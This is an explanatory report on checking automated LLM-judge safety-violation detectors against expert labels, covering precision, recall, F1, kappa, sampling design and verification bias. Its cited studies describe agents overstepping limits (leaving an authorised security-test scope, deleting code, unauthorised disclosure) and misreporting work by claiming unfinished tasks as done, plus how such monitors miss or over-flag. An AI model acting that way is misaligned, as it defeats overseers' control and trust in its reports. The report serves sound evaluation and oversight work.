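# Checking an automated safety-violation detector against an expert: precision, recall, F1 and Cohen's kappa when violations are rare

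## What is being checked, and which numbers describe the result?

A safety-violation detector is an automated system that reviews what an AI system has written or done and marks each item as acceptable or as a violation of some rule. An item may be a single chatbot answer, a whole conversation, or the record of an agent, which is an AI system that works through a task by itself using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The detector is usually a language model. An evaluator gives it the item and a description of what counts as a violation, and it returns a verdict. Practitioners call such a model an "LLM-as-a-judge", an autograder or a scanner. The figures in safety reports for how often a model broke the rules are often counts of these verdicts.

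To find out how far to trust the detector's verdicts, evaluators ask a domain expert to label a small sample by hand, then compare the expert's labels with the detector's. Interpreting the comparison is harder than making it, because violations are usually a minority of the items, sometimes a tiny one, and several standard measures can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other.

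### Why evaluators use detectors, and why they check them

Checking only whether an agent finished its task misses most of what matters for safety. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that both fail. One makes a small syntax error and the other deletes an entire branch of the code repository, but both get the same pass/fail score. Only the record of what each agent did shows the difference, and such a record can run to thousands of actions, too many for people to read for every model and task.

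Simple word searches are also of limited use. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find agents that had refused their task. The search found a few cases, but models refused in varied language, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. The researchers therefore moved to a language-model scanner that could take the whole record into account.

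A language model can also apply the same rubric to ten records or ten thousand. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists scale and consistency as the attractions of automated grading. It also tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide deals mainly with capability tests, but this advice applies at least as strongly to safety, where a detector can repeat the same mistake across many records.

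*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with memory, provides an example. A human annotator reviewed 855 pairs of responses that a Claude model had judged. Among the responses produced with memory, the detector flagged 287 as unsafe, while the annotator found 177 unsafe. The detector caught 175 of those 177 and missed two, but it also flagged 112 responses that the annotator considered safe. Relying on the detector's count alone would have overstated the number of unsafe responses by about 60 percent relative to the annotator's count.

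### One audit of 100 records

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents that carry out authorised security tests stay within scope. The client sets the scope, meaning the systems and actions that are open to the tester. The researchers ran eight models on 30 tasks, each designed so that an agent can reach the objective only by leaving the scope. An agent that submits the right answer has therefore committed a violation, and a short script can check for this.

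The script can establish much less when an agent submits nothing, because the agent may have respected the scope or may have violated it without obtaining anything to submit. The script proved a violation in 227 of the 1,440 runs under a stated scope. The researchers used a detector to check the other 1,213.

Their detector is Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, with tools for searching a record and retrieving individual steps. It receives the agent's instructions, the scope and a rubric that lists what the task forbids. It must return a verdict of violation or no violation, and a violation verdict must cite at least one specific action and the part of the scope that the action crosses. A single forbidden action makes the whole record a violation. An attempt counts even if the target system responds with an error, but considering the action does not.

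The detector flagged 331 of the 1,213 records and left 882 unflagged. In 46 of the flagged records, the secret answer appears in the record's text, which proves the violation independently of the detector. For the other 285, the detector's verdict is the main evidence, and these make up about half of the 558 violations that the benchmark reports.

Caldwell and colleagues had one domain expert label 100 of the 1,213 records. They drew 50 from the flagged records and 50 from the unflagged ones, so that the sample would contain enough flags for false alarms to show up. The expert did not see which model had produced a record, the script's findings or the detector's verdict. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flags, rejected the other 14, and found no violations among the 50 unflagged records.

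A two-by-two table holds the whole result:

| | Expert: violation | Expert: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector: flagged** | 36 correct flags (true positives) | 14 false alarms (false positives) | 50 |
| **Detector: unflagged** | 0 misses (false negatives) | 50 correct clearances (true negatives) | 50 |
| **Total** | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. Most textbooks use the names in brackets, where "positive" means that the detector flagged the record. The table treats the expert as right by definition, so if the expert wrongly cleared a record, the detector's correct flag counts as a false alarm.

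### Six measures from four counts

The usual measures are all ratios of the four counts in the table. They differ in which counts they use, and especially in their denominators.

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading | Value in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (correct flags + misses) ÷ all items | Share of items that are violations | 36 ÷ 100 = 36% |
| Accuracy | (correct flags + correct clearances) ÷ all items | Share of items on which detector and expert agree | 86 ÷ 100 = 86% |
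| Precision | correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false alarms) | Share of flagged items that are violations | 36 ÷ 50 = 72% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | correct flags ÷ (correct flags + misses) | Share of violations that the detector flags | 36 ÷ 36 = 100% |
| Specificity | correct clearances ÷ (correct clearances + false alarms) | Share of non-violations that the detector leaves unflagged | 50 ÷ 64 = 78% |
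| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 84% |

Recall matters to someone who relies on a clean verdict, while precision matters most to someone who has to act on a flag. At 72% precision, roughly one flag in four is a false alarm on an agent that did nothing wrong. Which measure deserves more attention depends on how the flags are used. Kirgis and colleagues consider an evaluator looking for coding agents that delete a database. Such events are rare enough for a person to check every flag by hand, so false alarms do little harm and the evaluator should concentrate on avoiding misses. In ScopeBench, however, flags go straight into a published violation rate, so every uncorrected false alarm makes an agent look worse than it is.

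Specificity and precision both depend on the 14 false alarms, but they have different denominators. The detector flagged 14 of the 64 records the expert cleared, a false-alarm rate of 22% (one minus the specificity). Those 14 were 28% of the 50 records the detector flagged (one minus the precision). The two percentages are close here only because 64 and 50 are close. In a set with very few violations, they can be far apart, and most of the records a detector flags can be false alarms even when its specificity is excellent.

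Accuracy is the most intuitive measure but the least useful one when violations are rare. Chicco and Jurman (2020) warn in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that it gives an overoptimistic picture whenever one class is much larger than the other. For one label in the *Remembering More, Risking More* audit, the detector made 81 correct flags, 80 false alarms, no misses and 694 correct clearances. Its accuracy was 775 out of 855, or 90.6%, even though about half its flags were wrong. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored 774 out of 855, or 90.5%.

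F1 avoids this problem by leaving out correct clearances. The formula in the table is equivalent to 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses), which for ScopeBench is 72 ÷ 86. If the expert had labeled another thousand unflagged records and found them all clean, accuracy would have risen from 86% to almost 99%, but F1 would not have changed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it also stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with 100% recall and 10% precision has an ordinary average of 55% but an F1 of only 18%.

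Because F1 combines precision and recall into a single figure, it doesn't show which kind of error the detector makes. A detector with perfect precision and 72% recall would also have an F1 of 84%, but it would miss more than a quarter of violations. For most safety purposes, it would be very different from the detector in ScopeBench. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive, as Chicco and Jurman point out. Scoring the ScopeBench detector on how well it recognises clean records would give an F1 of 88% from the same table.

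Half of the 100 records are flagged because Caldwell and colleagues chose the sample that way. In the full set of 1,213, the detector flagged only 27%. This does not affect precision, which uses only flagged records. Prevalence, accuracy and specificity mix flagged and unflagged records in a proportion that the researchers fixed, so their values in the table do not describe the full set. In particular, the 36% prevalence does not estimate how often agents left their scope. When the researchers weight the sample back to the real proportions, specificity rises from 78% to 90.5%. Recall and F1 also mix the two groups, and weighting leaves them unchanged only because the expert found no misses. One miss among the 50 unflagged records would have represented about 18 records in the full set.

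### Matching the expert and agreeing with a colleague

Everything so far concerns validity, which here means whether the detector's verdicts match the reference. Reliability is whether interchangeable labellers give the same labels. *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* makes the same distinction, using precision, recall and F1 to compare classifications with the truth and a separate statistic to measure whether classifiers agree with each other.

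Precision and recall suit the validity question because they require someone to decide which set of labels is the truth. If the ScopeBench detector were the reference and the expert were scored against it, the 72% and the 100% would swap. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers beyond what their flagging rates alone would produce, and it stays the same whichever labeller is the reference. This symmetry fits kappa's original use. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* presents the kappa family of statistics as a measure of reliability among people who sort material into categories, and Chicco and Jurman note that researchers only later adopted Cohen's version for scoring classifiers.

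The distinction is easy to miss because both questions produce the same kind of table. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how AI agents make claims about their identity on a social platform, includes a check that looks almost exactly like the one in ScopeBench. A second language model, which could not see the first model's verdicts, relabelled 50 records that the first had flagged and 50 that it had not. It confirmed 19 of the 50 flags and flagged none of the other 50 records. The 38% confirmation rate is not a measure of the first model's precision, because the second model's labels are no more authoritative than the first's. Where the two differ, the first may have raised a false alarm or the second may have missed something, and we cannot tell which from the table. The result is a finding about reliability, because it shows that two models applying the same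 instructions disagreed a lot.

High agreement would not have shown that the judgments were correct either. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) describes reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, since several coders may share the same mistaken interpretation. Something similar seems to have happened in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), where four language models judged whether a medical AI had responded appropriately to incomplete information. On a subsample of 50 items, all four approved responses more often than the stricter clinician did, by 14 to 32 percentage points. The sample is small, and another clinician might have applied a different standard. Still, adding a fifth judge that was also too lenient would have made agreement look better without correcting the leniency.

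Published work does not strictly separate reliability from validity. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, uses "reliability" for the match between a language-model judge and human annotators, which this report calls validity. Researchers also use kappa to measure validity. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026) studies how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis. It compares three language models' ratings with a human consensus and reports kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. The researchers chose kappa over F1 because they expected most ratings to be negative and considered kappa robust to that imbalance. Chicco and Jurman, by contrast, left kappa out of their comparison of measures, partly because it is so sensitive to how often each label occurs.

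Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing the measure according to what the detector has to identify. If there is an objective answer, such as whether a tool call succeeded, one careful annotator can supply the reference, and precision, recall and F1 are appropriate. For a matter of judgement, such as harmfulness or tone, they recommend several raters and a measure of their agreement. Scope violations fall somewhere between the two. A single expert may seem sufficient because the ScopeBench rubric spells out what each task forbids, but five annotators who labelled a separate set of 100 ScopeBench records were unanimous on only 68.

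## How should the sample be drawn and labelled?

The simplest way to choose records for the expert is to draw them at random. Every proportion in a random sample, including prevalence, estimates the same proportion in the full set. But when violations are rare, a random sample small enough for an expert to label contains very few. At 2% prevalence, 100 records contain two violations on average. About 13% of such samples contain none, and another 27% contain exactly one. An evaluator cannot calculate recall from a sample with no violations, and can only get 0% or 100% from a sample with one.

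A larger sample would help, but an expert would have to read many more records. The ScopeBench sample contained 36 violations, and at 2% prevalence an expert would have to read about 1,800 random records to find that many. Evaluators therefore choose a sample with more violations, or more flags, than a random draw would contain. They then can't use some of the measures, because the sample no longer resembles the full set.

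Suppose a detector reviews 10,000 records, of which 200 are violations. It flags 180 of the violations and 490 of the 9,800 clean records, so its recall is 90%, its specificity 95% and its precision 27%. The table compares four ways of choosing 100 of these records. "Directly" means from the unweighted counts.

| How the evaluator chooses | Violations expected | Estimated directly | Not estimated directly |
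|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | All measures, but recall very roughly | None |
| 50 flagged and 50 unflagged records | 13 | Precision; share of violations among unflagged records | Recall, specificity, prevalence |
| By features of the input, blind to the verdict | Depends on the features | Recall and specificity for the kind of case chosen | Precision and prevalence in the full set |
| 50 violations and 50 clean records, by expert label | 50 | Recall and specificity | Precision and prevalence |

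### Sampling by the detector's verdict

Caldwell and colleagues sampled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged records. This split let them calculate precision directly, as well as the share of violations among unflagged records, which was 0 out of 50. To calculate recall and specificity, the evaluator has to weight the two halves before combining them, because each flagged record in the sample represents about seven in the full set and each unflagged record represents about 18.

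At the same precision, a random 100 of the 1,213 records would have contained only about eight false alarms instead of 14. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) applies the same idea to detectors that return graded scores. The researchers drew 15 items from each of nine models and spread them evenly over the detector's score levels to estimate each level about equally well. Taking the same number from every model also kept a model with many borderline answers from dominating the check. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, which tests whether coding agents go beyond what the user asked for, Lim and Neo (2026) included borderline verdicts as a third group. They meant their check to catch gross miscalibration, not to bound the error rates.

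Sampling by verdict is much weaker at finding misses. In the made-up example, the detector misses one violation in ten, and these 20 misses are spread among 9,330 unflagged records. A sample of 50 unflagged records would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

Within each group, the draw still has to be random. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of how users mistreat chatbots, one author relabelled a 10% slice of each validation task, but the rows in some tasks were not in random order. In one task, five of the seven true positives were among the first 22 rows. The slice contained far more true positives than a representative draw would have, so its agreement figures do not describe the whole task. Shuffling the rows before taking the slice would have avoided this.

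### What happens when the expert sees only flagged items

Labelling the unflagged half is tedious because nearly every record in it is clean, and some evaluators leave it out. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares AI agents across benchmarks, checked at least 30 flagged runs on each of three benchmarks. It reported only precision, because confirming a false alarm in a long transcript is much easier than finding a miss. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looks for risky pairs of "skills", packaged instructions that an agent can load. It sampled 200 of 47,075 flagged candidates to estimate what share of the flags were real.

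These designs are sound if the researchers only want to measure precision. A sample of only flagged records cannot contain missed violations, so recall calculated from it would be 100% for any detector that had caught at least one violation. The sample also cannot contain correctly cleared records, so a single false alarm would make specificity 0%.

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein wrote about "work-up bias" in 1978, and Begg and Greenes described the problem under its current name in 1983 and proposed a correction. In medicine it usually arises because the reference test is costly or invasive, so doctors order it mainly for patients whose first test was positive. The bias occurs even when people check some of the negatives, if they check them less often than the positives and then ignore the difference.

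Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example of 500 patients who have a scan. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The scan is normal in the other 400, and only 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan's recall is 50 out of 55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35 out of 60, or 58%.

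But the 40 patients with a normal scan and a biopsy represent all 400 with a normal scan. If cancer is as common in the rest of that group, about 50 of the 400 have cancer. By the same reasoning, about 67 of the 100 people with an abnormal scan have cancer. Recall is then 67 out of 117, or 57%, and specificity is 91%. The scan is therefore specific but not very sensitive, the opposite of how it first looked. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes errors in this direction as the general pattern when only people who test positive get the reference test.

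*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values, which include precision, remain unbiased if the choice of whom to verify depends only on the test result, but can be biased if other information about the patient also influences that choice. An evaluator would have this problem if they mostly checked flags from a model they already distrusted.

The same goes for an evaluator who labels whatever looks odd. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) treats the case in which a human labels only suspicious or borderline items as realistic enough to simulate. Such a sample is harder to correct than a planned 50/50 split, where the evaluator knows each record's chance of being sampled and can adjust for it, because nobody knows the chance that a record would strike someone as suspicious.

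Medical researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, of which 26% had the bias without their authors recognising it. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

### Balancing by the expert's label

An evaluator can also keep labelling until the sample has set numbers of violations and clean records. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Workerville* for a benchmark that puts agents under pressure from simulated bosses, colleagues and memories. The benchmark has a separate detector for each of three endpoints: unauthorised disclosure, destructive operations, and "production deviation", where the agent delivers deficient work without a legitimate reason. For each endpoint, three experts labelled candidate records until they had 100 safe and 100 unsafe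 ones.

This design gives recall and specificity directly, each from 100 records. It does not give a usable precision, because precision also depends on how many clean records the detector could wrongly flag, and the researchers chose that number. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a medical course text, notes that sampling people with and without a disease separately provides no information about prior or posterior probability, which correspond to prevalence and precision for a safety detector.

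Luo and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.0% and an F1 of 95.2% for production deviation. The accuracy means that the detector made ten errors in 200 records, and the F1 is only possible if nine or all ten were false alarms. Precision in the balanced sample was therefore about 91%. With the same recall and specificity, precision would fall to a little over 70% at 20% prevalence and to 17% or 18% at 2%.

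For unauthorised disclosure, accuracy and F1 were both 98.0%. The four errors could be split in any way between false negatives and false positives and still give these figures. F1 adds very little to accuracy in a balanced sample, and publishing the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives would have been more useful.

Balancing by label is also practical only where violations are common. Under the mildest conditions in Workerville, agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases, so experts would have to label about 600 random records to find 100 violations. At 2% prevalence, they would have to label about 5,000. If the candidates are drawn at random, it's worth recording how many of them are violations, because this gives the prevalence, which the balanced sample doesn't show.

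The medical course text also warns that researchers who pick known cases and known non-cases tend to end up with unusually clear ones, which makes a test look better than it is. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by starting from records whose status nobody knew and settling disagreements through discussion, so a disputed record could still enter the sample.

### Sampling by features of the input: a clinical study with three review sets

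An evaluator who can predict where violations are likely, without looking at the detector's verdicts, can sample more heavily there. Afrasyab (2026) did this in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* after two other samples had left recall uncertain.

Afrasyab gave four language models medical questions, many with important information removed. A violation was an "unsafe overconfident" response, such as a firm diagnosis that the available information did not support. Afrasyab compared a standard prompt with one that told the model to list the evidence and what was missing, and to avoid a definitive answer if the information was insufficient. The detector, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged 49.3% of responses to the standard prompt and 24.7% of responses to the second. Three physicians then reviewed three sets of responses to check the detector's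 accuracy.

| Review set | How Afrasyab chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 120 items | Balanced across models and prompts | Recall 100%, precision 15% |
| 90 items | Extra cases that GPT-5.4-nano flagged and a second detector, Claude Sonnet 5, cleared | Clinicians sided with Claude Sonnet 5 on all 46 disputed cases they could judge |
| 72 items | Incomplete questions and prompts that demand a firm answer, blind to all verdicts | 66 judgeable; recall 6 of 6, specificity 0.55, precision 0.18 |

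In the 120-item set, the detector flagged 44% of the responses, while a majority of clinicians judged only 6.7% unsafe. If all 120 could be judged, that is 53 flagged responses and eight unsafe ones. This is plenty of evidence that the detector flags too many responses, but its 100% recall is a weak result because it is based on only about eight violations. Afrasyab also considered both this set and the 90-item set too closely tied to the detector's own labels to be used for estimating recall.

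The 90-item set tests only which detector is right when the two disagree. Of 3,534 responses, GPT-5.4-nano alone flagged 1,147 and Claude Sonnet 5 alone flagged 15. The clinicians' verdict on the disputed cases was unanimous, but it came from only two of them because Afrasyab excluded the third's labels as unreliable. The verdict does not measure GPT-5.4-nano's overall precision, because the set deliberately over-represents flags that another detector had rejected.

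Afrasyab selected responses for the 72-item set only by how the question had been degraded and which prompt the model had received. Because the verdict played no part in the selection, it should not have inflated the detector's recall compared with other sets of similar cases. The published rates correspond to 33 flags, six correct and 27 false alarms, plus 33 correct clearances and no misses. The precision of 0.18 is specific to this mix of cases, and Afrasyab warns against applying it to the whole study.

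The "positive-enriched" selection enriched the set only slightly, raising the share of unsafe responses from 6.7% to 9.1%. Because the set was smaller, it contained only six violations, probably fewer than the 120-item set. It added independence from the verdicts but did not provide more violations for testing recall.

Of the eight responses that at least one clinician called unsafe, seven came from prompts that instructed the model to commit to an answer. Those prompts were an experimental control and not part of the main comparison. The recall estimate therefore mostly reflects how well the detector catches overconfidence induced by a prompt, which may be easier to detect than the overconfidence a model shows unprompted. Sampling by input features always has this limitation, so it works best when the chosen features resemble the conditions in which real violations occur.

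### The labelling protocol

The expert and the detector need to apply the same definition of a violation. A written rubric matters most for borderline cases. In one ScopeBench task, a client asks the agent to check whether an ordinary helpdesk account can read a restricted ticket, without changing who owns any ticket. Under the rubric, trying to open the ticket directly is the authorised test, while using an internal function to reassign it is a violation. Without the rubric, one expert might object to the first action and another might excuse the second.

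The labelling rules also need to cover failed attempts. ScopeBench counts them as violations, whereas Workerville does not count a failed attempt to send protected information as disclosure. Either rule is workable, but if the expert followed one and the detector the other, they would disagree on some cases for reasons unrelated to the detector's ability.

A single word in the definition of a violation can change a response's label. Afrasyab's introduction defines an unsafe response as a firm answer given on insufficient information "without clearly stating uncertainty and without requesting" what is missing. The methods section joins the two conditions with "or". A response that admits uncertainty but does not ask for the missing test result would be safe under the first definition and unsafe under the second. If the detector applied the second definition and the clinicians the first, this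 would account for some of the false alarms. It could not explain everything, because the two detectors disagreed on a third of the responses despite using an identical rubric.

The evaluator also has to decide what unit the expert will label. Dubois and colleagues distinguish signals in a single message from signals in a whole transcript, and the choice can change the results considerably. In the separate ScopeBench set, the five annotators marked individual actions, and Caldwell and colleagues counted an annotator as voting "violation" on a record if they had marked at least one of its actions. The annotators were unanimous on 88.1% of the actions, compared with 68% of the records. Annotators have many chances to disagree on a long record, and one disputed action can be enough to split the vote on the whole record.

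The unit of labelling should match the number the evaluator plans to publish, so a rate of violating records requires labels for whole records. It still helps to have the expert cite the specific action, because two people can agree that a record contains a violation while objecting to different things. If only part of a record counts, the expert needs to know which part. For example, Lim and Neo have a second model continue a real coding session. Their detector reads the original session for context but scores only the continuation.

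The expert should not see the detector's verdict before labelling. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies, ranks an independently created expert reference as the strongest form of validation and reviewing a sample of the detector's outputs afterwards as weaker. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks factual claims written by language models, used a weaker design of this kind. Experts saw each claim with the evidence and the detector's verdict, then said whether they agreed. They agreed 88% to 94% of the time for the two types of verdict that mattered most to the study, but some of that agreement may come from having seen the verdict first.

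It is hard to tell afterwards how much reviewers were influenced by what they were shown. *One note in three* (2026) examines errors that language models found in clinical notes written by AI. Two clinicians reviewed 33 of these findings, mixed with 13 candidates that a panel of models had not accepted as errors. The clinicians endorsed all 13 and rejected only one of the 46 items. The panel may have missed 13 real errors, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out the second explanation.

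Blinding should cover anything else that might sway the expert, such as the model's name. Afrasyab's clinicians saw only the case and the response, not the model's name, the prompt or either detector's verdict. But some prompts required section headings such as "EVIDENCE MISSING", so a clinician could probably have worked out which responses shared a format.

Some records are impossible to label, and an expert forced to choose would be guessing, so Afrasyab offered a "cannot judge" option. In the 90-item set, 21 responses were truncated or otherwise unjudgeable, and both detectors had flagged a disproportionate number of them. Excluding them probably removed some of the responses most likely to be violations. Evaluators who offer this option should therefore report how many flagged and unflagged items they excluded because of it.

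Finally, the sample should contain nothing that the developers used to build or adjust the detector. The ScopeBench researchers had the five-annotator set available while they developed their rubric and software, so good results on it could partly reflect that familiarity. They therefore had an expert label 100 new records. Luo and colleagues' detectors use a memory of labelled examples. The researchers kept every validation record out of that memory and had a different group of experts label each set.

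Their separation was incomplete, however. They held out individual runs, but each of the 210 tasks recurs under 16 conditions and with six models, so a detector could still use an example from the same task. They also used the validation records to choose the best of three language models for the detector, then reported its score on those same records. With only three candidates, this probably inflates the score very little, but testing the chosen model on a fresh sample would have removed the doubt.

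## How can a detector miss no violations and still raise false alarms?

Misses can occur only among violations and false alarms only among clean records, so neither count limits the other. In the ScopeBench audit, the detector's recall would have been 100% whether it had flagged all 64 clean records or none of them.

In the extreme case, a detector that flags every record misses no violations, so its recall is perfect on any sample that contains one. But its specificity is zero, and its precision equals the prevalence. On the 100 ScopeBench records, such a detector would have a precision of 36% and an F1 of 53%, which does not look obviously bad. Perfect recall is therefore impressive only if the detector also leaves most clean records unflagged.

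### Trading misses for false alarms

Some detectors give each record a score and flag the records that score above a threshold the evaluator picks. If every violation scored higher than every clean record, a threshold between the two groups would produce no errors. In practice the scores overlap, so lowering the threshold to catch more violations also flags more clean records.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures this for "false successes", where an agent reports finishing a task that it has not finished. Flagging the 5% of records with the highest scores caught 51% of the false successes. Flagging 10% raised recall to 72%, but half of the flags were then false alarms. These figures imply that precision was about 70% at the stricter threshold, and that only about three in ten of the additional flags were correct. Lowering the threshold further usually adds more false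 alarms for each additional violation caught.

The detector limits which trade-offs you can get by changing the threshold. The detector in that study is a conventional classifier based on word frequencies. At the same 10% flag rate, the strongest language-model judge tested caught only 13% of the false successes.

Many language-model detectors return a verdict without a score, so the evaluator has no cutoff to adjust, but changing the wording of the rubric has much the same effect. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five models a strict and a lenient version of the same safety policy. Both covered the same risks, but the strict version used phrases such as "any violation" and the lenient one "clear and significant violations". Switching from the strict version to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts on 200 agent records, depending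 on the model. Of the 516 changes, 515 were from unsafe to safe.

Those changes don't necessarily correct errors, because the definition of a violation also changed. A detector with a broad rubric raises false alarms when the expert applies a narrower rubric or reads the same one more narrowly.

A rule that flags a whole record for one bad action also tends to produce high recall and many false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one in 200 harmless actions, and its errors are independent. It would flag 22% of clean records that contain 50 actions. When a record contains several forbidden actions, the detector needs to catch only one of them to flag the record correctly. ScopeBench uses this kind of rule and allows agents up to 100 tool calls, so some false alarms are unsurprising.

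A long checklist in a rubric can also cause false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for excessive praise at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The detector's rubric listed several triggers, including three praise phrases in a short span, and any one of them was enough for a flag. As a result, the detector flagged warm but specific feedback on a student's work. The researchers rewrote the rubric so that a response had to fail clearly and as a whole, and the phrase count alone was no longer enough.

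They revised 21 detectors in similar ways. They changed the model for some, and for most they ran the model several times and raised a flag only if every run agreed. Requiring unanimity works like a stricter threshold. If three runs each wrongly flagged 10% of clean items and erred independently, all three would flag only 0.1% of them. But if each run caught 90% of violations, the unanimity rule would catch only 73%. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects are smaller in practice.

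On a benchmark of 2,482 cases, the revisions cut the number of flags from 4,002 to 88. Precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9% and correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so the old settings had raised more false alarms and caught fewer violations. The researchers tightened some rubrics and softened others. They audited the two sets of flags by different methods and tuned the detectors on this same benchmark, but neither seems likely to explain a change this large.

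The evidence on misses is weaker. The revised detectors caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe failures, but the researchers had written those cases to be unambiguous. A stricter detector is most likely to miss moderate and borderline violations, and that set contained none.

### How prevalence determines precision

To see why precision falls as violations become rarer, consider the share of all records that fall into each kind of flag. Correct flags make up a share equal to recall × prevalence. False alarms make up a share equal to the false-alarm rate × the share of clean records, or (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

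precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

This is Bayes' rule, which here converts the probability that a violation is flagged into the probability that a flagged record is a violation. The table applies it to 10,000 records and a detector with ScopeBench's weighted error rates (100% recall and a 9.5% false-alarm rate).

| Prevalence | Violations, all flagged | False alarms | Precision |
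|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 475 | 91% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 760 | 72% |
| 5% | 500 | 903 | 36% |
| 1% | 100 | 941 | 10% |

When prevalence falls from 20% to 1%, false alarms rise only from 760 to 941, because most records are clean in both cases, while correct flags drop from 2,000 to 100. Precision falls sharply because there are fewer violations to find, even though the detector is no worse at judging individual records.

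The 20% row is close to ScopeBench's violation rate. If 72% of the 331 flags are correct, about 238 of the 1,213 records are violations, or just under 20%. If only 1% of records were violations, about nine in ten of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

The ratio of correct flags to false alarms equals (recall ÷ false-alarm rate) × (violations ÷ clean records). With perfect recall and rare violations, about half of the flags are wrong when the false-alarm rate equals the prevalence. A detector for violations that occur in one record in 1,000 therefore needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of its flags to be correct. Raising recall from 90% to 100% helps little, because it adds only one correct flag for every nine, whereas halving the false-alarm rate doubles the number of correct flags per false alarm.

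In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for faulty citations, GPT-5.1 would have a precision of 4.0% at a prevalence of 2%, so about 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the faulty citations but had a precision below 3%. These figures imply that they also flagged more than half of the valid citations. GPT-5.1 caught fewer faulty citations than they did but was more precise because it raised far fewer false alarms.

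All these calculations assume that error rates stay fixed as prevalence changes, which may not be true of real data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors that look for agents under an attacker's control. One detector ranked an attacked record above a record without an attack 88% of the time. With its threshold set to catch about 80% of attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for each correct flag at 2% prevalence. But several of the detectors flagged deliberately difficult negatives more often than ordinary harmless records, so their precision also depended on which negatives the researchers included.

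ScopeBench's clean records come from tasks in which an agent can succeed only by leaving the scope, and many of those agents probably worked close to the boundary. On routine tasks with few violations, the false-alarm rate might be lower than 9.5%, which would make the table's bottom rows too pessimistic. An evaluator would have to label some routine records to find out.

### What the detectors wrongly flagged

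*Remembering More, Risking More* reports results separately for three sets of office tasks. Two are synthetic and take place in a medical practice and a university registrar's office. The third uses real emails from the energy company Enron. The figures below are for responses produced with memory, and the false-alarm rates are calculated from the published counts and precision.

| Set | Responses | False alarms | Misses | Precision | False-alarm rate |
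|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical practice | 417 | 52 | 0 | 67% | 17% |
| University registrar | 252 | 58 | 2 | 47% | 29% |
| Enron emails | 186 | 2 | 0 | 90% | 1% |

Precision was highest in the Enron set, where violations were least common (about 10%), so prevalence does not explain these differences. The detector flagged far fewer of the clean responses in that set. *Remembering More, Risking More* attributes most of the false alarms in the synthetic sets to ordinary professional work that the detector mistook for violations.

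Most false alarms concerned confidentiality. Across all three sets, the detector wrongly reported 95 confidentiality violations, 26 actions beyond the agent's authority, and 11 violations of the other two types in the breakdown. Its precision on confidentiality was 39%. In one case, it reported a leak when the agent answered a student's question about his graduation status using his own record. In another, it reported that a response had disclosed a patient's information when the response did not mention that patient.

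A stricter threshold might have helped with the student case but probably not with the invented disclosure. The researchers sorted 159 disagreements between the detector and the annotator, and attributed 78 to over-restriction, 31 to invented evidence and 26 to confusion about whose data the agent had returned. A clearer rubric could reduce over-restriction by specifying which disclosures are routine, while checking that quoted text occurs in the response could catch invented evidence.

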